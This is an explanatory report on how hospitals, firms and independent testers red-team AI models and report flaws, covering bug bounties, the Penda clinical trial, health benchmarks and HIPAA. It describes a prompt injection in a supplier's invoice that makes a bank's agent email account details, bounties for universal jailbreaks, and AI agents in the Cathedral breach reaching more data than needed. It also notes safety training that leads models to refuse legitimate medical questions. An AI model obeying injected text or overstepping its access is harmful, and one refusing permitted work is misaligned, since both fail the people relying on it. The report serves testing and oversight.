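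In 2023 OpenAI invited experts in fields including healthcare, finance and education to join the OpenAI Red Teaming Network. It wanted a standing pool of testers so that it would not have to recruit again before each launch. Applicants had to have expertise in a relevant field and no conflicts of interest, but they did not need experience with AI.

OpenAI pays members for the projects they work on, which may take as little as five to ten hours a year. It picks people for each project, so a member might test one model and not be told about the next. The work is under NDA and may stay confidential indefinitely, though OpenAI has published many red-teaming findings. Members can discuss general practices and findings with one another.

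The network does not appear to be recruiting. Applications closed on December 1, 2023, and OpenAI's page still carried that notice in June 2026. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* still listed the network as part of the company's testing a year after applications closed. Anyone who wants to join now would have to wait for a new round or for OpenAI to approach them.

The call was for individual experts, who may not be allowed to tell their employers about the risks they find. Suppose our pharmacist joins and finds that an unreleased model overlooks a penicillin allergy. Her hospital uses an earlier version that may do the same. If her agreement resembled the published excerpts, she could not warn her colleagues about the possible danger to patients, or use what she had learned for anything except the testing.

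Her employer should settle this before she signs. It could ask for an exception for urgent risks to patients. One excerpt permits disclosures that the law requires, but a hospital may want to act on a danger that no law obliges anyone to report. The hospital could also have someone else test its own assistant. The same excerpt exempts information developed independently by people who had no access to the confidential material, so a colleague without that access could report a failure that she could not.

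The hospital also has to decide who owns the test cases she writes, who keeps the fee, and whether she may use its unpublished protocols. She should not use patient records at all. If the hospital buys from OpenAI or is building a rival product, she may have a conflict of interest. The network might not want her as a tester, and the hospital might not want her choosing its next supplier.

### Chatterbox Labs and Amazon Nova

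A contract between companies avoids some of these problems. Chatterbox Labs, a testing firm now owned by the software company Red Hat, tested Amazon's Nova models during their development. According to Red Hat, the work covered how the models responded to adversarial prompts and whether they refused requests that broke Amazon's policies. Chatterbox's software made progressively stronger attempts against a model until one succeeded or it had none left to try.

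Chatterbox and Amazon agreed on the broad categories of risk, but Chatterbox did not show its test set to the people training Nova. This kept Amazon from training the models, even by accident, to pass those particular tests. Scientists from both sides met periodically to discuss the results and identified several areas in which early versions needed more safeguards. Amazon improved how the models refused requests and behaved in long conversations.

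Under OpenAI's 2024 method, the lab gets the testers' prompts. It can then repeat the test, but its model is also more likely to learn the test. A hospital could give the lab twenty invented patient cases and keep another two hundred to check whether the next version has really improved.

Red Hat describes the procedure and a few general lessons. Among them are that safety does not improve steadily as models become more capable, and that a model trained to refuse more harmful requests may begin to refuse legitimate ones, such as a doctor asking about a lethal dose in order to avoid it. Red Hat withholds the attacks for security reasons. It also gives no failure rates from before or after Amazon responded, and does not identify the versions that needed work. Another company that builds on Nova can therefore learn that testers found problems and that Amazon responded, but not whether those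 problems ever affected its own application.

Red Hat also sells the testing software, so it has a commercial reason to describe the project as a success. It plans to build the software into its AI products, where deployers could use it on their own models. Chatterbox was hired as a specialist in adversarial testing and doesn't run a hospital or school itself. The case is good evidence that a lab will let another company into its development process, but weaker evidence that it would let in a hospital.

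### What the bounties pay for

People can take part in a bug bounty without being invited to a particular project. OpenAI has run a security bug bounty since April 2023. By March 2026, the company had rewarded reports of 409 vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. That month, OpenAI (2026) added a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that could cause real harm but aren't security vulnerabilities in the usual sense.

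OpenAI's safety bounty covers three main areas. The most important to deployers is agents, AI systems that take actions such as browsing or sending email. OpenAI will pay for reports that an attacker's text can take over someone's agent and make it do harm or leak sensitive data. It will also pay for reports of its agents taking forbidden actions at scale on OpenAI's own website, or doing anything else that could plausibly cause material harm. The other two areas are leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways around its account controls, such as evading a ban.

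The rules exclude jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions, and general breaches of content policy that have no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse. OpenAI may pay for unlisted flaws case by case if they provide a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives the top reward as $7,500, for a severe problem that the tester can reproduce consistently and reports with clear remedies.

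For a report of a hijacked agent to qualify, the behaviour must also be reproducible at least 50% of the time. This threshold spares OpenAI's staff from investigating flukes. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* mentions that the open-source project curl ended its bounty in January 2026 after receiving too many unreliable reports, some written with AI.

But an attack can be useful to a criminal even if its success rate is far below OpenAI's 50% threshold. If an attack works one time in ten and each attempt is independent, a criminal who sends a company seven invoices has a 52% chance of at least one success. The announcement also doesn't specify how many times a tester must try. Ten attempts would be too few to show reliably that an attack meets the threshold, because an attack that works 40% of the time would still succeed five or more times in 37% of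 ten-attempt tests.

OpenAI and Anthropic both pay more for some other findings.

| Scheme | Top reward | What it pays for | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | about $172,000 with bonuses | vulnerabilities in its software | the public |
| OpenAI safety bounty | $7,500 | hijacked agents, abuse, leaks of proprietary information | the public |
| OpenAI biology bounty | $50,000 | jailbreaks that defeat its biology safeguards | accepted applicants, under NDA |
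| Anthropic model safety bounty | $35,000 | jailbreaks that defeat its biology safeguards | accepted applicants, under NDA |

The first figure dates from November 2026, when OpenAI raised its security rewards. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026), an ordinary critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT earns up to $30,000 before bonuses, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. The maximum with bonuses, $172,000, is about 23 times the top safety reward. The gap exists partly because criminals and governments will also pay for a way into ChatGPT accounts, while a list of bad prescriptions has no other buyers.

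### An invoice, a dose and an essay

Suppose a bank's agent reads suppliers' invoices, and text in one of them makes it email account details to a stranger. If the agent is an OpenAI product and the attack works at least half the time, the case fits OpenAI's safety bounty almost exactly. If the bank built the agent itself on an OpenAI model, its claim is weaker, because OpenAI describes the bounty as covering OpenAI's own products and the weakness may lie in the bank's software. The bank could try to reproduce the attack in ChatGPT's agent with invented accounts, but it would also have to follow the terms set by the owners of any connected outside tools.

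Wrong dosing advice fits none of the listed categories. The hospital could try the case-by-case clause, since a tenfold overdose is a direct path to harm, although it would harm the patient and the user is the doctor. The requirement for a discrete remedy is a bigger obstacle, because a dose-checking program added by the hospital would fix only its own assistant. OpenAI's security bounty rules, as of November 2025, described model safety issues as "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". The rules excluded hallucinations and directed people to an unpaid feedback form, which the pharmacist would probably have to use.

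Biased essay grading is harder still to submit, because no single mark need look wrong. A teacher might give the model the same essays under two sets of pupils' names and compare the marks. If repeated marks for one essay vary with standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard error of the average difference over $n$ pairs is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

If $\sigma$ is one mark, 200 pairs give a standard error of 0.1, which is enough to detect a bias of 0.3 marks. Those 400 gradings would establish a flaw with no attacker, no moment of harm and no obvious patch, and OpenAI's bounty would almost certainly reject it. But Ahmad and colleagues list bias in decisions about educational access among the things red teamers should look for, so OpenAI might pay a teacher for her time on the same problem if it had invited her to test.

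Anthropic's public bounty covers security. The rules it published in May 2026 exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which it asks people to report by email with enough detail to reproduce them. The dosing and grading reports would go to that email address, while the invoice attack would qualify for the bounty only if it exposed a weakness in Anthropic's code or infrastructure. Google made a similar distinction when it opened a reward scheme for its AI products in October 2025. It offered to pay for attacks that make a product take harmful actions or leak data, but directed people to use the products' feedback buttons for complaints about what a model had written.

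### The biology bounties

The labs pay for bad answers in one subject, biology. OpenAI and Anthropic both reward people who find a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across many biology questions.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to all five of its biology safety questions with one prompt. In July OpenAI (2026) made the program permanent, moved it to GPT-5.6 and doubled the reward. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the harmful answers are. Anthropic gives participants free access to a version of its latest model for testing.

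Both schemes are private. OpenAI's 2026 terms put every prompt, answer, finding and message under NDA. Anthropic's participants may reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to disclose a jailbreak even after Anthropic has fixed it. Anthropic may use their submissions indefinitely. Secrecy makes sense when a finding could help someone make a biological weapon, but a participant who suspects that a jailbreak also works on a competitor's model needs Anthropic's consent before describing it to that competitor. In ordinary security work, by contrast, Anthropic encourages researchers to report separately to every affected company.

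These schemes weaken the argument that bounties can't cover model behaviour. OpenAI did this by setting five questions and a standard for passing. A lab could do the same for medical prescribing by inventing a set of patients and rewarding testers who find any new class of case in which the model overlooks an allergy.

A better reason not to offer a bounty for these mistakes is that bounties suit rare flaws. The best model that Chen and colleagues tested chose exactly the right drugs less than half the time. A lab that paid for each mistake would spend a lot of money to learn that its model makes many. It would get more from red teaming, in which it pays pharmacists by the hour to say which mistakes matter.

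### Safe harbour and the Cathedral dispute

People who probe someone else's system risk a lawsuit, so bounty rules usually include a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue or punish testers who comply. OpenAI's November 2025 rules authorise testing that complies with its policy and extend the safe harbour to research on model behaviour. Testers must keep their findings confidential until OpenAI releases them, which it aims to do within 90 days. If they come across other people's data, they must stop, report it at once and delete their copies.

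Anthropic promises not to take legal action against a researcher who, "in our sole determination", makes a good-faith effort to follow its rules. Researchers may exploit a weakness only as far as needed to prove it exists, must avoid reading communications or other data, and must report any data they access by accident. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) does not cover adversarial testing of its models. Anthropic therefore gives a hospital that tries hard to make its model give dangerous advice less assurance against legal action than OpenAI does, though a pharmacist who asks about one invented patient is unlikely to need that assurance.

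A dispute arose in October 2026 over a breach of Anthropic by Cathedral, a security startup founded by former members of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting service. Cathedral's researchers tried to break in for several days without success. They then deployed AI agents, which found a way in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, the agents reached meeting transcripts, Slack messages, and information on salaries and job offers. Cathedral reported the breach through Anthropic's bounty programme.

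Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said that source code and model weights were untouched, that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems.

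Cathedral replied that it had accessed minimal data, in line with industry practice. It also notified the makers of the affected software, according to Inc. Russia, citing *The Washington Post*. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious. He thought they showed a gap in how Anthropic dealt with outside software suppliers.

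Both companies had reasons to favor their own accounts. Cathedral sells cybersecurity services to the US government and gains from an alarming result, while a mild one helps Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. Their accounts do not really contradict each other on the main point, because Cathedral could have read little and still told Anthropic less than it had actually done. Settling whether it underreported would require comparing the agents' logs with what Cathedral told Anthropic.

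Anthropic's rules support its position on the narrower question of how much access was necessary. A tester needs to open only one salary record to prove that salary records are exposed. Cathedral's best answer is that a company needs to know how far an intruder could get, and a tester who stops at the first way in can't tell it that. Agents make the question harder because they may open many files before a person has looked at any of them.

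Anthropic's disclosure policy does not cover systems that its suppliers own or run. Its safe harbour is a promise from Anthropic alone, so a supplier could still sue a tester who got in through its systems. Anthropic evidently expects some reports about third parties' systems, because its bounty rules offer $100, at its discretion, for vulnerabilities that third parties fix in coordination with it. Hospitals face the same difficulty when their assistant runs on one firm's model, another's cloud and a third's records software, and they would need permission from all three before testing the whole system.

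Anthropic's sole discretion also limits how much testers can rely on the promise, because they learn whether it applies only after the test. Some discretion is unavoidable, since otherwise any intruder could claim to have been doing research. A contract signed beforehand can be more specific about which systems the agents may enter and when they must stop. Cathedral found such an arrangement with OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. On November 2, Clubic reports, OpenAI announced a security sprint in which Cathedral's researchers would work with OpenAI's teams to look for vulnerabilities.

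## Health: clinics and physicians as testers of OpenAI's models

One of the fullest public accounts of a company testing a lab's model in everyday work comes from Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has trained for about three years and works without a doctor in the room. In 2024 Penda began giving these officers a second opinion from a language model through a tool it calls AI Consult.

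### How Penda built AI Consult

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a paper by staff of Penda and OpenAI, describes two versions of the AI decision support tool. In the first, a clinician pressed a button in the patient's electronic record to ask for comments. Penda's quality team audited 100 cases and found no unsafe advice. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits, and they often ignored correct comments.

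The second version, from January 2025, runs automatically. When a clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the record system sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, without the patient's identifiers. Penda's instructions to the model include a summary of local guidelines. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggestion, but the clinician still makes every decision. Green means no concern, yellow appears as a bell that the clinician may ignore, and red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before going on.

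Much of the work was deciding when to interrupt clinicians. Penda first tried checking the notes when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. In testing, acknowledging one red alert could trigger a check of half-written notes, which produced another red alert. Early versions also flagged real gaps in the medical history, but filling them all would have changed too much about how clinicians write notes, so Penda relaxed the threshold for flagging them.

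Clinicians found more problems after the launch. Some alerts asked for tests that the clinics did not offer. The tool also flagged a child's record when it lacked a blood pressure reading, which Penda does not routinely take, according to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025). Penda staff watching clinicians at work found that advice was arriving too late because the model was receiving so many requests at once. Engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds. Clinicians could also rate each response, and about 13% of their ratings in the first two weeks were thumbs-down. The weekly figure later stayed between 4% and 7%.

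Penda could fix all of this by changing its instructions to GPT-4o or its own software. A hospital in Ohio using the same model would have had little use for most of these fixes. OpenAI heard about them because it paid for the study and advised on the tool's development, and several of its staff co-wrote the paper. Few deployers work this closely with a lab.

### What the 2025 study found

From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in 15 clinics. For the other half, the tool logged alerts that the clinicians could not see. The paper reports a total of 39,849 visits, but its two groups, of 20,589 and 18,990, add up to 39,579. OpenAI's announcement gives 20,859 for the first group, which matches the total, so the paper's figure probably has two digits swapped.

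OpenAI selected 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to rate the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main part of the study, which began in March, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These are relative reductions. The paper also estimates that the tool prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits, which makes it possible to work out the error rate without the tool:

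$$\frac{1}{13.9 \times 0.127} \approx 57\%.$$

The tool helped, but reviewers still found a meaningful treatment error in about 49% of the visits where clinicians had it. The same calculation for diagnosis gives a fall in the error rate from about 35% to 29%.

Reviewers often disagreed about what counted as an error. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, two physicians rating the same treatment had an agreement score of 0.22. Random disagreement is more likely to hide a real effect than to create a false one. A bigger worry is that AI Consult led clinicians to write longer notes, and reviewers who see only the notes may mistake better documentation for better care.

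The tool had little effect until Penda pushed clinicians to use it. At the start, clinicians using it left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as colleagues who never saw the alerts. The share fell to 20% after Penda appointed a respected clinician in each clinic to promote the tool, coached people individually and showed them how they ranked.

Patients did not report a clear benefit. When Penda phoned them eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients never answered. Korom and colleagues also found that patients whose clinicians had given them inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than patients who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Patients seem to like leaving with medicine, so a clinic that tuned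 its assistant to their satisfaction might repeat OpenAI's mistake with GPT-4o.

### Two deaths

Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven in the AI group and five in the other. Each group had one death.

A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician who did not have the tool. Running silently, the tool had logged several red alerts calling for a closer examination of the heart and lungs. In the AI group, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died. The tool had recommended reassessing the child's breathing and giving oxygen, but nobody knows whether the clinician saw the recommendation. This happened early in the first month, when red alerts did not appear reliably and Penda was not yet recording who acknowledged them. The reviewers thought correct use of AI Consult might have prevented both deaths.

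Testing GPT-4o alone would not have revealed what went wrong in the infant's case, because the model's advice was good. The other death is uncomfortable because Penda's computers held a warning that nobody was reading, although the silent group was no worse off than usual, since a clinic without AI Consult would have had no warning at all.

The reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm. But in three reports, the tool failed to suggest a safer option. One involved a drug that patients should not take in the first three months of pregnancy. This is the same kind of omission as the missed penicillin allergy. OpenAI could probably learn the most about its model from these three reports.

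### Did patients benefit?

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a randomised trial of AI Consult in Penda's 16 clinics. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in.

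Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported the 23% as a decrease in treatment failures and noted that it was not statistically significant. That description does not show that the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool.

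The result can change direction after adjustment because the two groups came from different mixes of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, while Pipeline supplied 90 and 585. If failures were more common at clinics that supplied mostly AI patients, the raw totals would make the tool look worse than it was. Adjusting for this is reasonable, but an estimate that changes sign after adjustment, with an interval that includes the possibility of no effect, is weak evidence of a benefit.

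The trial was also too small to detect a modest reduction in failures. Its designers had planned for a tool that would halve failures, from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The results are consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

AI Consult did improve the notes. Physicians who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to approve of the diagnosis and treatment plan when the clinician had the tool. They also examined 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but 4% somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in about a fifth of these cases. There were 33 serious adverse events in the trial, including six deaths, and independent reviewers attributed none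 of them to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues caution that the trial could not rule out rare harms.

The tool cost about 4 cents a patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents, which might be reason enough for a clinic to keep it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in designing or analysing the trial. Two authors from Penda hold stock options in the company. The trial tested a May 2025 version of GPT-4o, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 before the results came out. A lab that waited for a trial like this before each model change would wait more than a year.

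### From a physician's criticism to a score

OpenAI gets faster feedback from physicians outside the clinic. It works with more than 260 physicians across 60 countries and 26 specialties, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). They read example answers, describe what a good answer would do and point out failures such as misplaced confidence or missing advice to seek care. By June 2026 they had reviewed more than 700,000 responses.

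OpenAI turns their criticisms into rubrics, which are lists of things an answer should or shouldn't do. HealthBench, the public benchmark it released in May 2025, has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria. The median conversation has 11, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a Chinese benchmark of the same type. Each criterion is worth up to 10 points or carries a penalty, TechRound explains. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) describes the next step, in which another model, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria the answer meets. If $w_i$ is the number of points for criterion $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the score is

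$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{w_i>0} w_i}.$$

A physician's rubric for the patient with the penicillin allergy might give an answer 10 points for noticing the allergy, 7 for offering a suitable alternative, 5 for asking what happened last time and 3 for a clear dose. It might subtract 10 for recommending a penicillin, such as amoxicillin. An answer that does everything except ask about the earlier reaction would score 20 out of 25, or 80%. One that recommends amoxicillin with a clear dose and earns no other points would score −7, or −28%.

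The rubric penalizes the mistake, but an average can hide it. If a model scores 80% on 99 similar cases and −28% on this one, its average is 78.9%. Someone comparing two versions could easily dismiss a one-point drop as noise. To find rare and dangerous failures, a hospital would do better to ask for a list of the cases with negative scores.

In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a harder set of 525 tasks in clinical consultation, writing and research. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, about a third of the tasks came from red teaming by physicians, and OpenAI overrepresented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. Scores on the set therefore don't show how often a model fails in normal use. Physicians with unlimited time and web access, but no AI, scored 43.7 out of 100. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1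 on its own and 59.0 in ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free version for American health professionals that OpenAI launched at the same time.

By September, OpenAI's highest score was 64.7, for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the benchmark deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 because longer answers have more chances to meet criteria. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which lowered its score by 3.5 points.

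*InclusionMed* (2026), an independent comparison of 22 models, published in November, broke the results down by type of task. Among the ten models that did best across its five benchmarks, the median score on HealthBench Professional was 69.1 for communicating with patients but only 47.0 for medical calculation and 48.8 for safety and ethics. Even GPT-6 Astra, the best of the ten at calculation, scored only 56.3. All ten did worse at planning treatment than at assessing patients. Psychiatry had the lowest median of the six specialties.

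Ordinary users also contribute to OpenAI's tests. The company takes ChatGPT conversations in which users flagged a factual error, removes identifying details and checks whether a new model makes the same mistake. Mistakes by a hospital's prescribing assistant would not enter this collection, because the assistant runs through the API and not through ChatGPT.

### What outsiders found in ChatGPT Health

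OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for the public, in January 2026. A month later, *Nature Medicine* published *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, by Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls the study the product's first independent safety evaluation.

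Clinicians wrote 60 short patient cases across 21 clinical domains. The researchers ran each case under 16 conditions that varied the context, which produced 960 responses. According to Digital Health Insights, three physicians had independently decided how urgent each case was, using guidelines from 56 medical societies. Their scale had four levels, from non-urgent to emergency.

ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. It recommended getting checked within 24 to 48 hours to patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, and to patients whose breathing was about to fail. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that it also exaggerated the urgency of 65% of the non-urgent cases. It did well on cases in between. Ramaswamy, quoted in Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails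 to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*, said it also handled textbook emergencies such as strokes well but struggled when the danger was less obvious. Sometimes it described the danger correctly in its explanation but still recommended waiting.

One peer reviewer argued that most people ask chatbots about less urgent problems and would call 911 in a true emergency. Another pointed out that written vignettes are not real conversations with patients. These are good reasons not to read the 52% as the share of real emergencies that ChatGPT Health misses. But people who ask a chatbot before calling 911 are probably unsure whether they have an emergency, and the study found the tool weakest in such cases.

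The 960 responses also contain less information than the number suggests, because 16 versions of one vignette are not 16 different patients. If $\rho$ is the correlation between responses to the same vignette, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{960}{1 + 15\rho}.$$

With a correlation of 0.5, that comes to about 113, and only some of those would be emergencies. A different set of vignettes might have given a figure well above or below 52%, but sending someone with ketoacidosis home for two days would be just as unsafe.

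In June, OpenAI presented evidence that its models had improved. In 3,500 reviews, physicians compared answers from several models with answers written by other physicians. They found that GPT-5.5 Instant missed warning signs or a needed referral less often than older models or the physicians who wrote answers. OpenAI chose the conversations itself and did not rerun the 60 vignettes, so the comparison doesn't show how many of the original mistakes remain.

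HealthBench includes conversations about when to send someone to hospital, so OpenAI's invited physicians had considered emergencies. They may even have reported this problem before launch, but OpenAI publishes how many answers they have reviewed and not most of what they found. The scoring may be one reason the problem remained. An answer that describes ketoacidosis accurately, asks sensible questions and then recommends waiting two days could keep most of its points, depending on how the criteria are weighted. The researchers scored only the level of urgency, so the rest of an answer could not make up for a bad recommendation. They also changed the circumstances of each case systematically, which made shifts in the advice easier to notice than they would be for a physician reviewing separate answers.

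*InclusionMed* screened 388 candidate benchmarks, and none of those it kept was aimed mainly at patients and the public. It dropped the original HealthBench because it no longer separated the models well. HealthBench Professional covers questions from clinicians, so it does not fill this gap.

### What a US hospital may send to a lab

In the United States, a hospital that wants to show a lab where its model went wrong must comply with HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. Before the hospital sends identifiable patient information to a company that will handle it on the hospital's behalf, the two must sign a business associate agreement. This contract limits what the company may do with the information and requires it to protect the data and report breaches. OpenAI offers this agreement as an option with ChatGPT for Clinicians. A doctor who pastes a patient's record into a chatbot without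 such an agreement in place has probably broken the law.

The agreement lets the lab work for the hospital, which can include investigating why the hospital's assistant failed. It doesn't generally let the lab keep the record to improve a model for everyone else. For that, the hospital would normally need to get the patient's written authorisation or de-identify the record first. The lab can do the de-identifying only if the agreement permits it.

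HIPAA offers two ways to de-identify a record. The simpler one is a checklist called Safe Harbor, which is unrelated to the safe harbor promises that protect people who test software. The hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier for the patient and the patient's relatives, employers and household. These include names, phone numbers, record numbers, full-face photographs, most places smaller than a state, and all dates connected with the patient except the year. Ages above 89 become "90 or older". The hospital must also not know of any way to identify the patient from what is left.

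Alternatively, a qualified expert can determine that the risk of identification is very small, given who will receive the data and what else they could look up. The expert must document the method and result. This approach can preserve useful details, such as the number of days between a prescription and a reaction, but it takes time and money. It suits a large collection of records better than a single odd prescription.

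Both methods work best on data in neat columns, but identifying details can turn up anywhere in a transcript. A doctor may mention that the patient's husband is the headteacher, paste in a letter with an address at the bottom, or misspell a name so that a filter misses it. The model may then repeat the name in its answer. Penda trained its clinicians to leave patient identifiers out of their notes, but its data team still found possible identifiers in about 5 of every 10,000 notes. At that rate, if notes are independent, a batch of 5,000 has about a 92% chance of containing at least one. A filter that caught 95% of them would reduce this to about 12%. Even that may be too much for a hospital's lawyers, and transcripts from a busy American ward could contain many more identifiers than Penda's notes.

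### From one transcript to a risk pattern

A hospital can often avoid sharing the transcript at all. Suppose that on March 3, 2026, a doctor in a small coastal town pastes a referral letter for Thomas Reed, a 91-year-old retired ferry captain with a chest infection, into the prescribing assistant. The allergy field in his record is empty, but the letter mentions that he got hives after taking Augmentin at his granddaughter's wedding. The assistant recommends amoxicillin, and a pharmacist stops the order because Augmentin contains amoxicillin.

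| Detail | What the hospital does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Name, record number, town | Deletes them | On HIPAA's list |
| March 3, 2026 | Keeps only the year | On HIPAA's list |
| Age 91 | Writes "older adult" | The exact age is on the list and probably doesn't matter |
| Ferry captain, granddaughter's wedding | Deletes them | Not on the list, but neighbours would recognise him |
| Hives after Augmentin, mentioned only in the letter | Keeps it | The likely cause of the failure |
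| Model version and prompt layout | Adds them | The lab needs them to reproduce it |

A clinician should help with this, because someone with no medical training might replace the brand name "Augmentin" with "an antibiotic" as a precaution, and the lab would then test the wrong thing.

Next, the pharmacist invents a patient with the same problem and runs the case 50 times. Say the model recommends amoxicillin in 18 runs. She then fills in the allergy field, runs it another 50 times, and the mistake disappears. Zero failures in 50 runs would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%, so she shouldn't call the problem solved. But she can now write something like this:

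> This model version may recommend amoxicillin when the allergy field is empty and a referral letter mentions a reaction to a brand-name penicillin. It did so in 18 of 50 runs with an invented patient. We saw no failures in 50 runs with the allergy field filled in. A pharmacist caught the one known case in patient care.

The hospital can send this, along with the invented case, to the lab, the firm that sold the assistant and the other nineteen hospitals. HIPAA no longer prevents this because the report describes no real patient, but the hospital's contracts with its suppliers may still restrict what it can say.

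### Patient safety organisations

A 2005 federal law already lets American hospitals voluntarily report errors to a patient safety organisation, a body that the government lists for this purpose. The organisation collects reports from many hospitals, looks for common causes and sends back advice. The material that a hospital prepares for it is confidential and privileged, so a patient's lawyer generally can't obtain it or use it in court, though this protection doesn't cover the medical record itself. Without the privilege, hospitals might reasonably fear that an honest account of a mistake would be used as evidence against them.

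The law covers errors in care regardless of the technology, so a hospital can report a bad answer from a general chatbot. If our twenty hospitals all reported to the same organisation and included the model version, that organisation could pool their allergy cases.

Getting the information to the lab is harder, because the confidentiality that encourages hospitals to report also restricts who may read the reports. The law makes an exception for companies that must report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about a product it regulates, but a lab that sells a general chatbot will usually not qualify. The organisation can share findings that identify no patient, hospital or clinician. A hospital can also write a separate flaw report for the lab, based on its own tests and ordinary records instead of the protected material. The hospital would be wise to decide at the start whether to do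 this, and to keep the two files apart.

### Medical device reports

When a medical device may have caused or contributed to a patient's death, an American hospital must tell the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days. For a serious injury, it must tell the manufacturer, or the FDA if it doesn't know who made the device. Manufacturers must also report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA, as well as malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. The FDA publishes many of these reports, so other hospitals can read them.

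General chatbots mostly fall outside this system, because US law defines a device largely by its intended use. A model sold for writing, coding and answering questions does not become a medical device just because a doctor asks it about a dose, while software sold to diagnose disease from X-rays is a device. The prescribing assistant lies somewhere in between. Congress has exempted some software that advises health professionals if, among other conditions, they can review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely mainly on it. That exemption does not cover advice to patients, so whether a product like ChatGPT Health counts as a device depends more heavily on what its maker says it is for. Agweyu and colleagues note that Kenya's device regulator decided AI Consult was outside its remit.

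Even if the prescribing assistant were a medical device, the hospital would not have to report the amoxicillin prescription that the pharmacist stopped, since nobody was hurt, but it could do so voluntarily. If a patient did suffer a serious reaction, the hospital would have to notify the manufacturer, which would probably be the firm that sold the assistant. The lab would learn of the injury only if that firm passed the report on.

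## Finance: Project Glasswing and what banks may tell one another

In 2026, a lab gave a few large companies a powerful tool for finding security holes. Smaller banks that ran the same software as those companies had reason to worry that the lab's contracts would stop anyone from telling them what the tool found.

### A model for selected partners

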